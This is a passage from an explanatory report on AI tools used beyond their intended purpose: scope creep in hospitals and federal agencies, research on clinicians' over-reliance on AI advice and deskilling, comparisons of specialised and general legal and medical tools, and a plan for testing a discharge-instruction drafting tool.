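Buyers may not notice when a product gains a new function. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the risks of AI features embedded in other software "unassessed capability expansion". Biometric Update describes a 2024 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general that raised a related problem at the FBI, where vendors may include AI functions that the bureau can't verify without technical details it doesn't usually receive. In these cases, the seller chooses the new function, and the buyer's original review doesn't cover it.

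### Developers build on somebody else's model

Many real products run on another firm's model, as the invented hospital's dictation tool does. Boston Children's Hospital built a chatbot called Internal GPT by connecting its own secure interface to OpenAI's models. Those models had no single stated use, so the hospital's developers had to decide what their product was for.

The developers began by linking the AI tool to the hospital's internal documents, so that staff could ask questions and get answers that cited the original source. Later they added guided tools for analysing research data and writing up meetings. The early users were split about evenly among administrators, researchers and clinicians. The developers are still working on more clinical functions, such as drafting doctors' letters to insurers explaining why a patient needs a treatment.

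The hospital has rules on which uses are allowed and what requirements a new tool must meet before wide use, including validation and continued monitoring. It also tells clinicians that they remain responsible for every care decision, which makes clear who is accountable for a mistake but doesn't make mistakes easier to notice. Arnett's article describes these rules but gives no test results, so it is better evidence that the process is sensible than that the tools are reliable.

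Stanford Medicine Children's Health built a similar chatbot, mainly for its nonclinical staff, who have used it about 350,000 times. They most often asked for help editing text. Half of all conversations came from 5% of users, and the organisation asked those users how they used it so that it could spread what worked. Keith Morse, its chief medical informatics officer, wants staff to gain experience on administrative tasks before anyone considers using language models to identify sepsis or direct care.

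Neither hospital fits Koops's description of function creep very well, because although their tools do more each year, someone has to acknowledge the change and argue for it. Both hospitals are now starting to adopt OpenAI for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells for this kind of work. So a use that customers invented has become a seller's stated purpose, much as programming did for language models in general.

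### Why uses keep widening

Language models have made it very easy to add a task. Boston Children's gives its staff a library of roughly 450 ready-made prompts, each of which a person can copy and adapt in a minute. Testing a new task takes much longer. If two doctors each spent five minutes checking every one of 200 sample summaries, they would need about 33 working hours between them. A team that can add a function so quickly will be tempted to postpone the testing.

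Staff shortages make this worse, because they make AI tools more attractive and leave fewer people to check what the tools produce. Gupta attributes adoption in health care mainly to workload, since doctors see more patients than they used to and the cases are more complex. The HHS office is short of investigators, but it needs experienced ones to judge ChatGPT's reading of the case law.

Early success with an AI tool encourages people to try it on other tasks. Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by when they signed up and found that use per person had grown in every group. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering new uses for abilities the models already had. Trying new uses is often worthwhile, but success at one task can make people trust the tool too much at the next.

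Many organisations also have no set point at which someone must review how a tool is being used. A purchase usually triggers a review, but a new prompt or a software update may not. US federal agencies do have a rule for when to apply extra safeguards, which is when an AI system's output is the "principal basis" for a consequential decision. Under the 2024 rules, it was enough for the output to "significantly influence" one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 entries across two years of agencies' lists of AI uses. It found 32 uses that had lost the status that requires these safeguards, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

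That may have been true when an official filled in the form. But a busy office can gradually start treating the software's suggestions as final answers, and because the software hasn't changed, nothing prompts the official to fill in the form again. The process also works poorly for uses that are classed as high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

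### What would show scope creep

Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. These figures measure adoption, so they don't prove scope creep. Part of the growth probably comes from clearer reporting rules, and the number of reporting agencies rose from 21 to 41 between 2023 and 2025.

A count like this can even rise more at an agency with no scope creep than at one with a lot of it. Suppose one agency buys ten new tools and uses each only for its stated purpose, which adds ten to its total. Another agency starts using a single summarising tool for ten new tasks, including decisions about benefits, but leaves them all under the original entry, so its total doesn't change. The Department of Justice has combined widely used tools into department-wide entries, which avoids counting them twice but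 can also hide differences in how each office uses them.

To detect creep, an agency would need to give each system a permanent identifier and record the purpose it first approved, the date of every new task, who agreed to the task, and what they tested. Some federal entries lack even the identifier, so researchers have to match them by name from year to year.

A chatbot company could follow the same people over time and publish the share of their messages devoted to each task every month. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but totals for all users can shift simply because different people have joined. Monthly shares for a fixed group would distinguish someone who tried a medical question once from someone who now asks every day, but they wouldn't show how much that person depends on the answers. Anthropic found that 22% of the people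 who asked Claude for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional, but could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

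## How far do people over-rely on AI tools?

Researchers measure how far an AI tool changes people's minds by asking them to answer a question, showing them the tool's output, and then asking for a final answer. They count how often people accept wrong output (over-reliance) and reject correct output (under-reliance).

Suppose the hospital's doctor works through a series of written cases in this way, and her first diagnosis differs from the tool's in 100 of them. The tool is right in 60 of these, and she switches to its answer in 45. It is wrong in the other 40, and she switches in 20 of those. She has accepted half of the wrong outputs and rejected a quarter of the right ones. Cases where she and the tool agreed from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether she would have switched if they had disagreed.

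Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may understate over-reliance in ordinary work. Answering first may make people think harder, whereas at work the output is often on the screen before they have formed a view. Many studies therefore skip the first answer and compare people who see right advice, wrong advice or none. This measures how much damage wrong advice does, but not exactly how often people accept it.

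No single figure describes how often people over-rely on AI. In several experiments, wrong advice from AI made even specialists much less accurate, but the researchers had planted far more errors than a working tool would normally make.

### How trust carries over to a new task

Suppose a doctor has used her hospital's tool for a year to suggest billing codes. She would get 80% of the codes right on her own, and the tool gets 95% right. She accepts 90% of its right suggestions and 80% of its wrong ones, since most wrong codes look plausible. Then she starts using the tool's diagnosis button and accepts its suggestions as readily as before, even though its diagnoses are right only 60% of the time and her own are right 80% of the time.

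Let q be the tool's accuracy, h the doctor's accuracy without it, a the share of right outputs she accepts, and o the share of wrong outputs she accepts. Then the accuracy of the doctor and the tool together is

q[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − q)(1 − o)h

The first part covers cases where the tool is right. She ends up right if she accepts its output, or if she rejects it and reaches the answer herself. The second part covers cases where the tool is wrong, so she has to reject its output and reach the right answer herself. With her habits, she is right 98% of the time when the tool is right and 16% of the time when it is wrong.

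| Task | Tool alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | 95% | 80% | 94% |
| Diagnoses | 60% | 80% | 65% |

The same habits that raised her accuracy by 14 percentage points on billing codes lower it by 15 on diagnoses. With those habits, a tool helps her only if it is right more than about 78% of the time. To return to 80% accuracy on diagnoses, she would have to reject about two thirds of the tool's wrong suggestions instead of a fifth.

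The formula assumes that her errors are independent of the tool's, so that she is right 80% of the time whether or not the tool is. In practice, an unusual case may well lead to errors by both. If she were right in only half of the cases the tool gets wrong, but still in 80% overall, her accuracy on diagnoses with the tool would drop slightly further, to 64%. The formula also assumes that after rejecting a suggestion, she judges the case as well as if she had never seen the suggestion, which is probably optimistic.

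### What wrong advice does to experts

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and sorted them into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. A computer suggested a category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

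| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who chose the correct category despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected it. So the inexperienced group accepted at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions, and the very experienced group at most about 55%. The true rates could be lower, since some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen a different wrong category.

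Sánchez warns that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on these readings. The total damage would therefore be smaller in real screening. But radiologists might still accept just as large a share of the errors that did occur, because someone who sees one error a month has little reason to stay on guard.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a general language model. Half of the doctors saw unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations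 for three of the six cases.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

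These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the whole 14-point gap came from the altered cases, flawed advice lowered the doctors' scores on those cases by about 28 points on average. The drop may have been larger for doctors who read the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

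The trial is good evidence that a model can mislead trained doctors even when they are free to ignore it. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately used many cases that the AI got wrong. But this kind of error is particularly hard to guard against, because people can double-check what a tool flags, but to catch what it misses they would have to do the whole job again.

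People over-rely on other people too. The same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI system. So part of the problem is how people take advice when they are unsure.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also get too little from a good tool. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

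If we treat these scores as rates of correct answers, which is only roughly right, we can use the formula to estimate how little the doctors used the model. With q at 0.92 and h at 0.74, a joint result of 76% means that they took up at most about a third of its right answers. They didn't necessarily read and reject the rest, since some may have asked the model poor questions and never received the better answer. Goh and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that doctors held on to their first impressions, but the trial tested neither.

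In one trial, doctors made errors by following a language model, while in another they gained almost nothing from a better one. These results are compatible. In the Pakistani trial, the researchers supplied ready-made recommendations, which take no skill to obtain. People can also stick to answers they feel sure of and defer to the model on others, whether or not the model is right.

### What happens to people's own skill

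Relying on a tool can be harmful even when its output is right, because someone who lets it do the work gets less practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils practising mathematics in Turkey. One group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A second had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only the textbook and their notes. Afterwards all three groups took an exam without AI.

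| Group | Practice grades, compared with the textbook group | Exam grades, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, so a pupil who would have scored 60 in the exam after practising with the textbook would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base. The practice grades had measured the combined performance of the pupil and the model. Pupils could not easily see the difference. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

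A pupil who copies a correct solution hasn't over-relied on AI in the strict sense, because the solution wasn't wrong. But a tool that supplies answers is poorly suited to teaching pupils how to find them. GPT Tutor largely removed the harm to learning, but its users' very high practice grades didn't lead to better exam results.

For experienced professionals, the concern is losing a skill they already have. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021 but kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

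One study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before an AI tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 procedures they did without the tool. According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the drop and thought over-reliance was partly responsible.

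Different patients could also explain a change like this. Zhou points out that the two groups differed, that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to have no AI, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, and that difference alone should have raised the detection rate slightly rather than lowered it. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, so doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous ones.

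A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

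| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish study estimated, but not a smaller one. However, the two studies counted different things.

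Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, so they may have come to expect the marks on the screen and looked less actively when there were none. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If that is right, doctors lose a habit of attention rather than a skill, and the habit soon returns.

Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the tool much, and so had no habit to unlearn. They found no more polyps with it than without it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The two studies don't settle whether routine AI use erodes skill. The evidence so far is more reassuring about lasting damage than about how doctors perform on days when the software is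 unavailable.

### Over-reliance in ordinary work

Outside experiments, researchers seldom know what someone would have decided without the tool. The best evidence comes from cases where someone later establishes the right answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

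That is far below the acceptance rates in the mammography experiment, probably in part because the clinicians could see the trace and many could read it themselves. Even so, a quarter is a high acceptance rate for a wrong result that anyone trained to read the trace could have caught.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, describes its results as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt a chatbot's output. The researchers compared notes that doctors wrote with and without the chatbot's assessment. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

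The trial is limited evidence about over-reliance. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly right, doctors who copied them would have written much the same things as doctors who reasoned for themselves. To detect over-reliance, the researchers would have to look separately at the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. The trial does make it unlikely that the chatbot pushed doctors' decisions in a consistent direction.

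Other evidence comes from individual failures by people whose job is to check things. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) describes how major news outlets reported in January that xAI was repairing its safeguards after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of girls. xAI had issued no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and reporters at Reuters apparently mistook the resulting post for the company's position. Other newsrooms then adapted the Reuters story. Grok could not investigate what had gone wrong, so the apology contained no information about it.

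Ball also describes a copyright case in which publishers' lawyers told a court that Google's Gemini had "confirmed" using a certain novel as training data. A model can't look up its training data, so this output is just plausible text. The example is less clear than the first, because the lawyers replied that their case rested on passages Gemini had reproduced word for word. They may have included its supposed admission for tactical reasons. The invented references in court filings are better examples of over-reliance, since a search would have shown that the cited decisions didn't exist.

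The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article that Sánchez cites.

These cases don't show how often people over-rely on AI tools. Journalists and judges notice invented references that reach a court, but nobody counts the ones lawyers delete before filing.

### Is over-reliance worse off purpose?

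Using a tool beyond its design purpose could do more harm in two ways. The tool might be wrong more often, in which case more errors get through even if people's habits stay the same, as happened when the doctor moved from billing codes to diagnoses. People might also accept a larger share of the wrong outputs. Testing this second possibility would require an experiment that changed only the tool's purpose, and none of the trials described here did that.

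Bastani and colleagues come closest to testing whether people over-rely more on AI tools used beyond their design purpose. They gave pupils the same underlying model through either a general chat window or GPT Tutor, a version built for teaching, and only the general one lowered exam grades. But GPT Tutor also had teachers' input and withheld answers, and those features presumably explain the difference. A general chatbot that a pupil had instructed to give only hints might have done as well, even though its seller offered it for general use. The trial also measured learning, not how often pupils accepted wrong answers.

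In the mammography experiment, radiologists saw ten correct AI suggestions, then followed many of the incorrect ones that came later. Trust built by the correct suggestions may have carried over, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show how much they added to the reliance. The task also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether trust carries over to a different task.

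Trials of AI tools built for one job can be only loosely compared with trials of general ones, because they tested different tasks. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, an AI tool raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. GPT-4, a general model, made no clear difference to the doctors in Goh's trial.

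Sánchez's explanation is that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the other results better than an explanation based on design purpose. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions thought they were using a product made for reading mammograms, and the British readers who were misled by missing marks were using a system made for finding breast cancer. In Goh's trial, the doctors seem to have relied too little on a general model.

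On the other side, Jim Everett, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Ball that AI systems are good enough at quite a few tasks to lull even people who know the risks into a false sense of security. This is plausible, and the billing example shows the same mechanism, but Everett described the pattern without reporting a measurement of it.

Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether doctors' trust in an AI tool's transcription carries over to its diagnoses. They could randomly assign some doctors to use the tool for a week of accurate transcription, then give every doctor the same diagnostic suggestions with the same errors. If the first group accepted more of the wrong diagnoses, their trust would have carried over. Researchers could also tell some doctors that the developer built the tool for dictation, to find out whether a stated purpose makes people more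 careful.

### What reduces over-reliance

A warning that makes people trust a tool less will usually make them accept fewer of its right outputs as well as fewer of its wrong ones. The formula shows why this can do more harm than good. The table below compares three doctors who are each right 80% of the time on their own. The first is the trusting doctor from the billing example, a warning has made the second sceptical of everything, and the third has become better at spotting errors.

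| Doctor | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | With a 95% accurate tool | With a 60% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 80% | 94% | 65% |
| Sceptical | 30% | 10% | 85% | 80% |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 96% | 84% |

People who are sceptical of the tool's outputs avoid the loss on diagnoses but miss most of the gain on billing codes. A remedy can work for both tasks only if it helps people tell which outputs are wrong.

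*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of one such remedy. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers produced the scores and colours by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

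Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the loss that flawed advice caused in the Pakistani trial, which involved a different model and different doctors. Because the researchers tested the two parts together, either could have produced the gain. A hospital using the method must also run three extra models for every question, and if those models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Other models may catch planted errors more easily than errors a model makes on its own.

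Another approach is to require people to give their own answer before they see the system's. Müller and colleagues cite research in which measures of this kind, which force people to think before accepting output, reduced over-reliance. But this takes time, and much of the tool's appeal was that it saved time. A doctor who spends two minutes of a nine-minute appointment writing down her own diagnosis has used more than a fifth of it. Hospitals could limit the requirement to decisions in which an error would be serious, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones those are.

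Explanations help if they make an answer easier to check. A summary that links each statement to the line of the note it came from lets the doctor verify a surprising claim in seconds. Müller and colleagues report that explanations that merely look authoritative don't reduce over-reliance. They also cite a study in which a language model's help made people better at checking factual claims, but made them worse when the model was convincingly wrong. Sánchez adds that many explanations of an AI system's output are approximations made afterwards, and may bear little relation to how the system reached it.

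The same research found that showing uncertainty changes how much people rely on a system. Whether it also makes them more accurate depends on how well the stated uncertainty matches the system's errors. If a system adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, people tend to behave more like those in the sceptical row of the table. If it hedges only where it often fails, people can use the hedges to decide which answers to doubt.

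Of the remedies, training has the least direct support. The 20-hour course did not fully prevent over-reliance among the Pakistani doctors, but nobody compared them with doctors who hadn't taken it. A course could be more useful if it let people practise on the tool they will use and see its mistakes, because general advice to think critically doesn't help a doctor recognise which outputs to doubt.

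To judge how far to rely on an AI tool, somebody has to know how often it is wrong and on which cases. The doctors in the traffic-light trial could see ChatGPT's score on a relevant test. A doctor who has just discovered that her dictation tool will produce a diagnosis has no such score, because nobody has tested the tool on that task.

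## How can one tell whether a system is fit for a task it was not built for?

A hospital with no test results for its dictation tool's diagnoses could buy a product made for diagnosis instead. That would make sense if systems built for a task reliably did it better than others. Law and medicine are good fields in which to check this, because specialised products there compete with general chatbots for the same users.

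### Specialised and general tools in law

Legal research services such as Westlaw and LexisNexis offer AI tools that search a legal database and give a language model the documents they find. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools of this kind, some of which sellers had advertised as free of hallucinations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general models on at least 58%. The figure for general models comes from a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, which found rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

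The gap is wide, but the two studies used different questions, so it doesn't show how much the specialised design helped. The models are also old, although newer ones aren't always better at this. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

Court cases over invented citations have largely involved consumer chatbots, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). That fits the idea that searching a database prevents inventions, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each kind of tool. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the specialised tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite real cases for principles that those cases don't support. This error is harder to spot than an invented case because a lawyer has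 to read the case, not just look it up.

### Specialised and general tools in medicine

OpenEvidence is a service that answers doctors' questions using medical literature. Two studies published in June 2026 compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions. One, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that the general models did better (described in Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The other, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenEvidence did better. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a preprint since updated with 2026 models, also found that specialised tools did better.

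| Study | Real cases or questions | How the researchers judged answers | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann and colleagues | 100 questions based on doctors' queries | 12 doctors rated them | General models |
| Feng and colleagues | 620 questions sent to OpenEvidence | 149 doctors compared them in pairs | OpenEvidence |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 cases that doctors had referred to specialists for advice | Against specialists' ratings of 4,249 possible actions | Four clinical tools |

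OpenEvidence disputes the NYU study. It says Oermann's team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the study after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal required. But in the study that favoured OpenEvidence, the company ran the survey and paid the doctors, although the researchers had no affiliation with it. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation.

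The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, while their own came from OpenEvidence. So each study's real questions came from the kind of tool that did better in that study. Doctors may well send different questions to each kind of tool. Adam Rodman, a doctor who uses both, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

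This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a public test. Its lead in accuracy (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) was 14 percentage points there, compared with 25 on its own users' questions. Another difficulty is that the doctors were giving preferences, and they made half of their judgements in about two minutes or less. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answers were shorter, but the general models might have done better if they had simply been told to write more.

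Wu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by scoring each system's recommendations against a fixed list of actions. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors, and as a group they beat the top general models even after the researchers prompted those models to be more complete. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm, compared with 37% if a system had recommended nothing. This is the best evidence of the three that specialised tools have an advantage in medicine, though it covers one kind of consultation.

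None of these comparisons measured what happened to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Even a trial that measures outcomes may not show whether specialisation matters. In 2025, researchers published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for psychotherapy. A trial that compares people who have such a chatbot with people who don't can show whether it helps, but not whether a general chatbot would have helped just as much. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one chatbot or the other.

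### What specialised training adds

Sellers can specialise a product by training the model further on medical text, and this often works. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher than the general models they were built from. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in the same comparison. Medical training also usually helped in *Medmarks* (2026), but a newer general model narrowly outscored one of the medical models on one of two sets of tests. A buyer of a specialised model may therefore be getting an older general model with some medical training, and the next general release may overtake it.

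Images are a partial exception. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, a paper by MedGemma's developers, reports that the medical model beat much larger general models on medical image tasks.

A specialised model can also be a poor fit for a task because its speciality is too broad. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared three models at sorting patients' requests into one hospital's categories. A very small model trained on the hospital's own data beat both a general language model and a medical one. The medical model contained a lot of knowledge about drugs, but the task required knowledge of how that hospital sorts requests. The comparison was uneven because only the small model had this training, but a buyer of a "medical" model would face the same problem.

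### What the label "purpose-built" predicts

A seller who calls a system purpose-built may mean that the developer trained it for the task, that somebody tested it on the task, or that the seller will take responsibility for how it performs. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Training is the hardest to infer from the label. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* points out that a clinical documentation tool may use the same family of models as a consumer chatbot. The seller may have added only a search function and some instructions, so a buyer has to ask what changed. Those additions can be valuable, and all four clinical tools in the study by Wu and colleagues search for documents before answering.

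Testing is better evidence of fitness than a vendor's claims or a system's intended purpose, provided that the test resembles the buyer's task. LexisNexis advertises surveys of the law in all fifty US states that take minutes instead of weeks, but *Benchmarking Legal RAG* notes that the company gives few technical details and that such claims still need independent testing. The health-cost algorithm was purpose-built and performed well on the test its developer cared about, but it underestimated Black patients' needs.

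Accountability determines whether anyone has to fix a known fault or pay for the harm, but it doesn't lower the error rate by itself. Whether the law requires approval for the use is a separate question.

So the label is a reason to put a product on the shortlist. In medicine and law, it probably also predicts fewer fabrications when the product searches good sources. It doesn't predict a particular error rate, or that the product will beat the latest general model. General performance can also help with the shortlist. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that algorithms that did well on randomly generated prediction tasks mostly did well on clinically meaningful ones too. But the best system on a list may still not be good enough, so it needs to be tested on the task itself before anyone decides to deploy it.

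### Planning a test for the dictation tool

Suppose the hospital now wants its dictation tool to draft discharge instructions, the sheets that tell patients which medicines to take at home, how to look after a wound and when to seek help. A nurse would edit and sign each draft.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose a six-stage method for evaluating AI in real use. Evaluators first ask people in the setting what matters to them, and then turn the answers into something they can observe. They plan a test, run it with realistic users, analyse the results, explain them to the people who must decide, and keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses. The hospital could follow a simpler procedure along the same lines, in which any step can end the project:

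| Step | Evidence that should stop the deployment |
|---|---|
| Name the task and who bears an error | Nobody can say who would notice a wrong instruction or answer for it |
| Compare the optimisation target with the task | The only good results measure something else, such as wrong words |
| List the errors that the target makes likely | A serious error is likely and the nurse has no means of seeing it |
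| Test on local cases | The test finds too many serious errors, or is too small to rule out an unacceptable rate |
| Test with the staff who will use the tool | More serious errors would reach patients than do now |
| Set limits and a date for review | Nobody has the time to check samples or the authority to switch the tool off |

A product sold for writing discharge instructions should go through the same steps, although its seller may already have done some of the work.

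"Write discharge instructions" is too vague a task to test. A better version would be "draft a one-page sheet in plain English, from the discharge note and medicines list, for adults going home after routine surgery". The system would save nurses time, but any errors would affect patients at home, who wouldn't have the notes to check the sheet against. So the hospital should ask former patients what they struggled to follow, as well as nurses what takes them longest.

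The tool's training gives little assurance that it will do this task well. It could meet every target it was trained on, from matching a transcriber's words to pleasing raters, and still produce a sheet that leaves out something a particular patient needs.

A seller might offer a measure that sounds more relevant. *KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark from the documentation company Knowtex, scores drafts by how little clinicians change them, and reports 97.99% for the company's own clinical notes. But a nurse may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because she missed a mistake. Knowtex also uses this measure as a training signal, which would reward an unnoticed error as much as a correct sentence. The score is another proxy, and the hospital shouldn't accept it as evidence that the instructions are safe.

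Knowing what a system was trained to do helps the hospital predict its errors. A text predictor tends to fill gaps with the usual wording, so it may give standard wound advice to someone who can't follow it. A model tuned for approval may soften a warning. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model lists a stopped drug as continuing, a rushed doctor signs the summary, and the patient ends up back in hospital. Missing instructions could be at least as dangerous. In the study by Wu and colleagues, over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, though those systems were advising doctors, not writing for patients.

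This list may lead the hospital to change the design before anyone tests it. The hospital could copy the medicines from its prescribing system so the language model never writes them. It could also show the nurse the discharge note beside the draft so she can check for missing instructions.

### What 300 clean drafts can show

High exam scores wouldn't show whether the drafts are good. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a study that tested 95 language models on 87 tasks using real clinical data and found that even the strongest were unreliable at everyday documentation. A local test can be fairly simple. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 507 written cases from a collection made in Kenya. Doctors then rated answers from five models and from Kenyan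 clinicians without knowing the source of each answer.

The hospital could pick 300 recent discharges at random, have the tool draft a sheet for each, and ask two clinicians to check every draft against the full record. It should run the tool exactly as the nurses will. When Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products by hand, the products scored lower than through a direct software connection, although the team ran the two tests at different times. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference, so the hospital should test a few reworded notes too. It should count these, and any deliberately difficult cases, separately from the random sample.

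Suppose the clinicians find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent drafts is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

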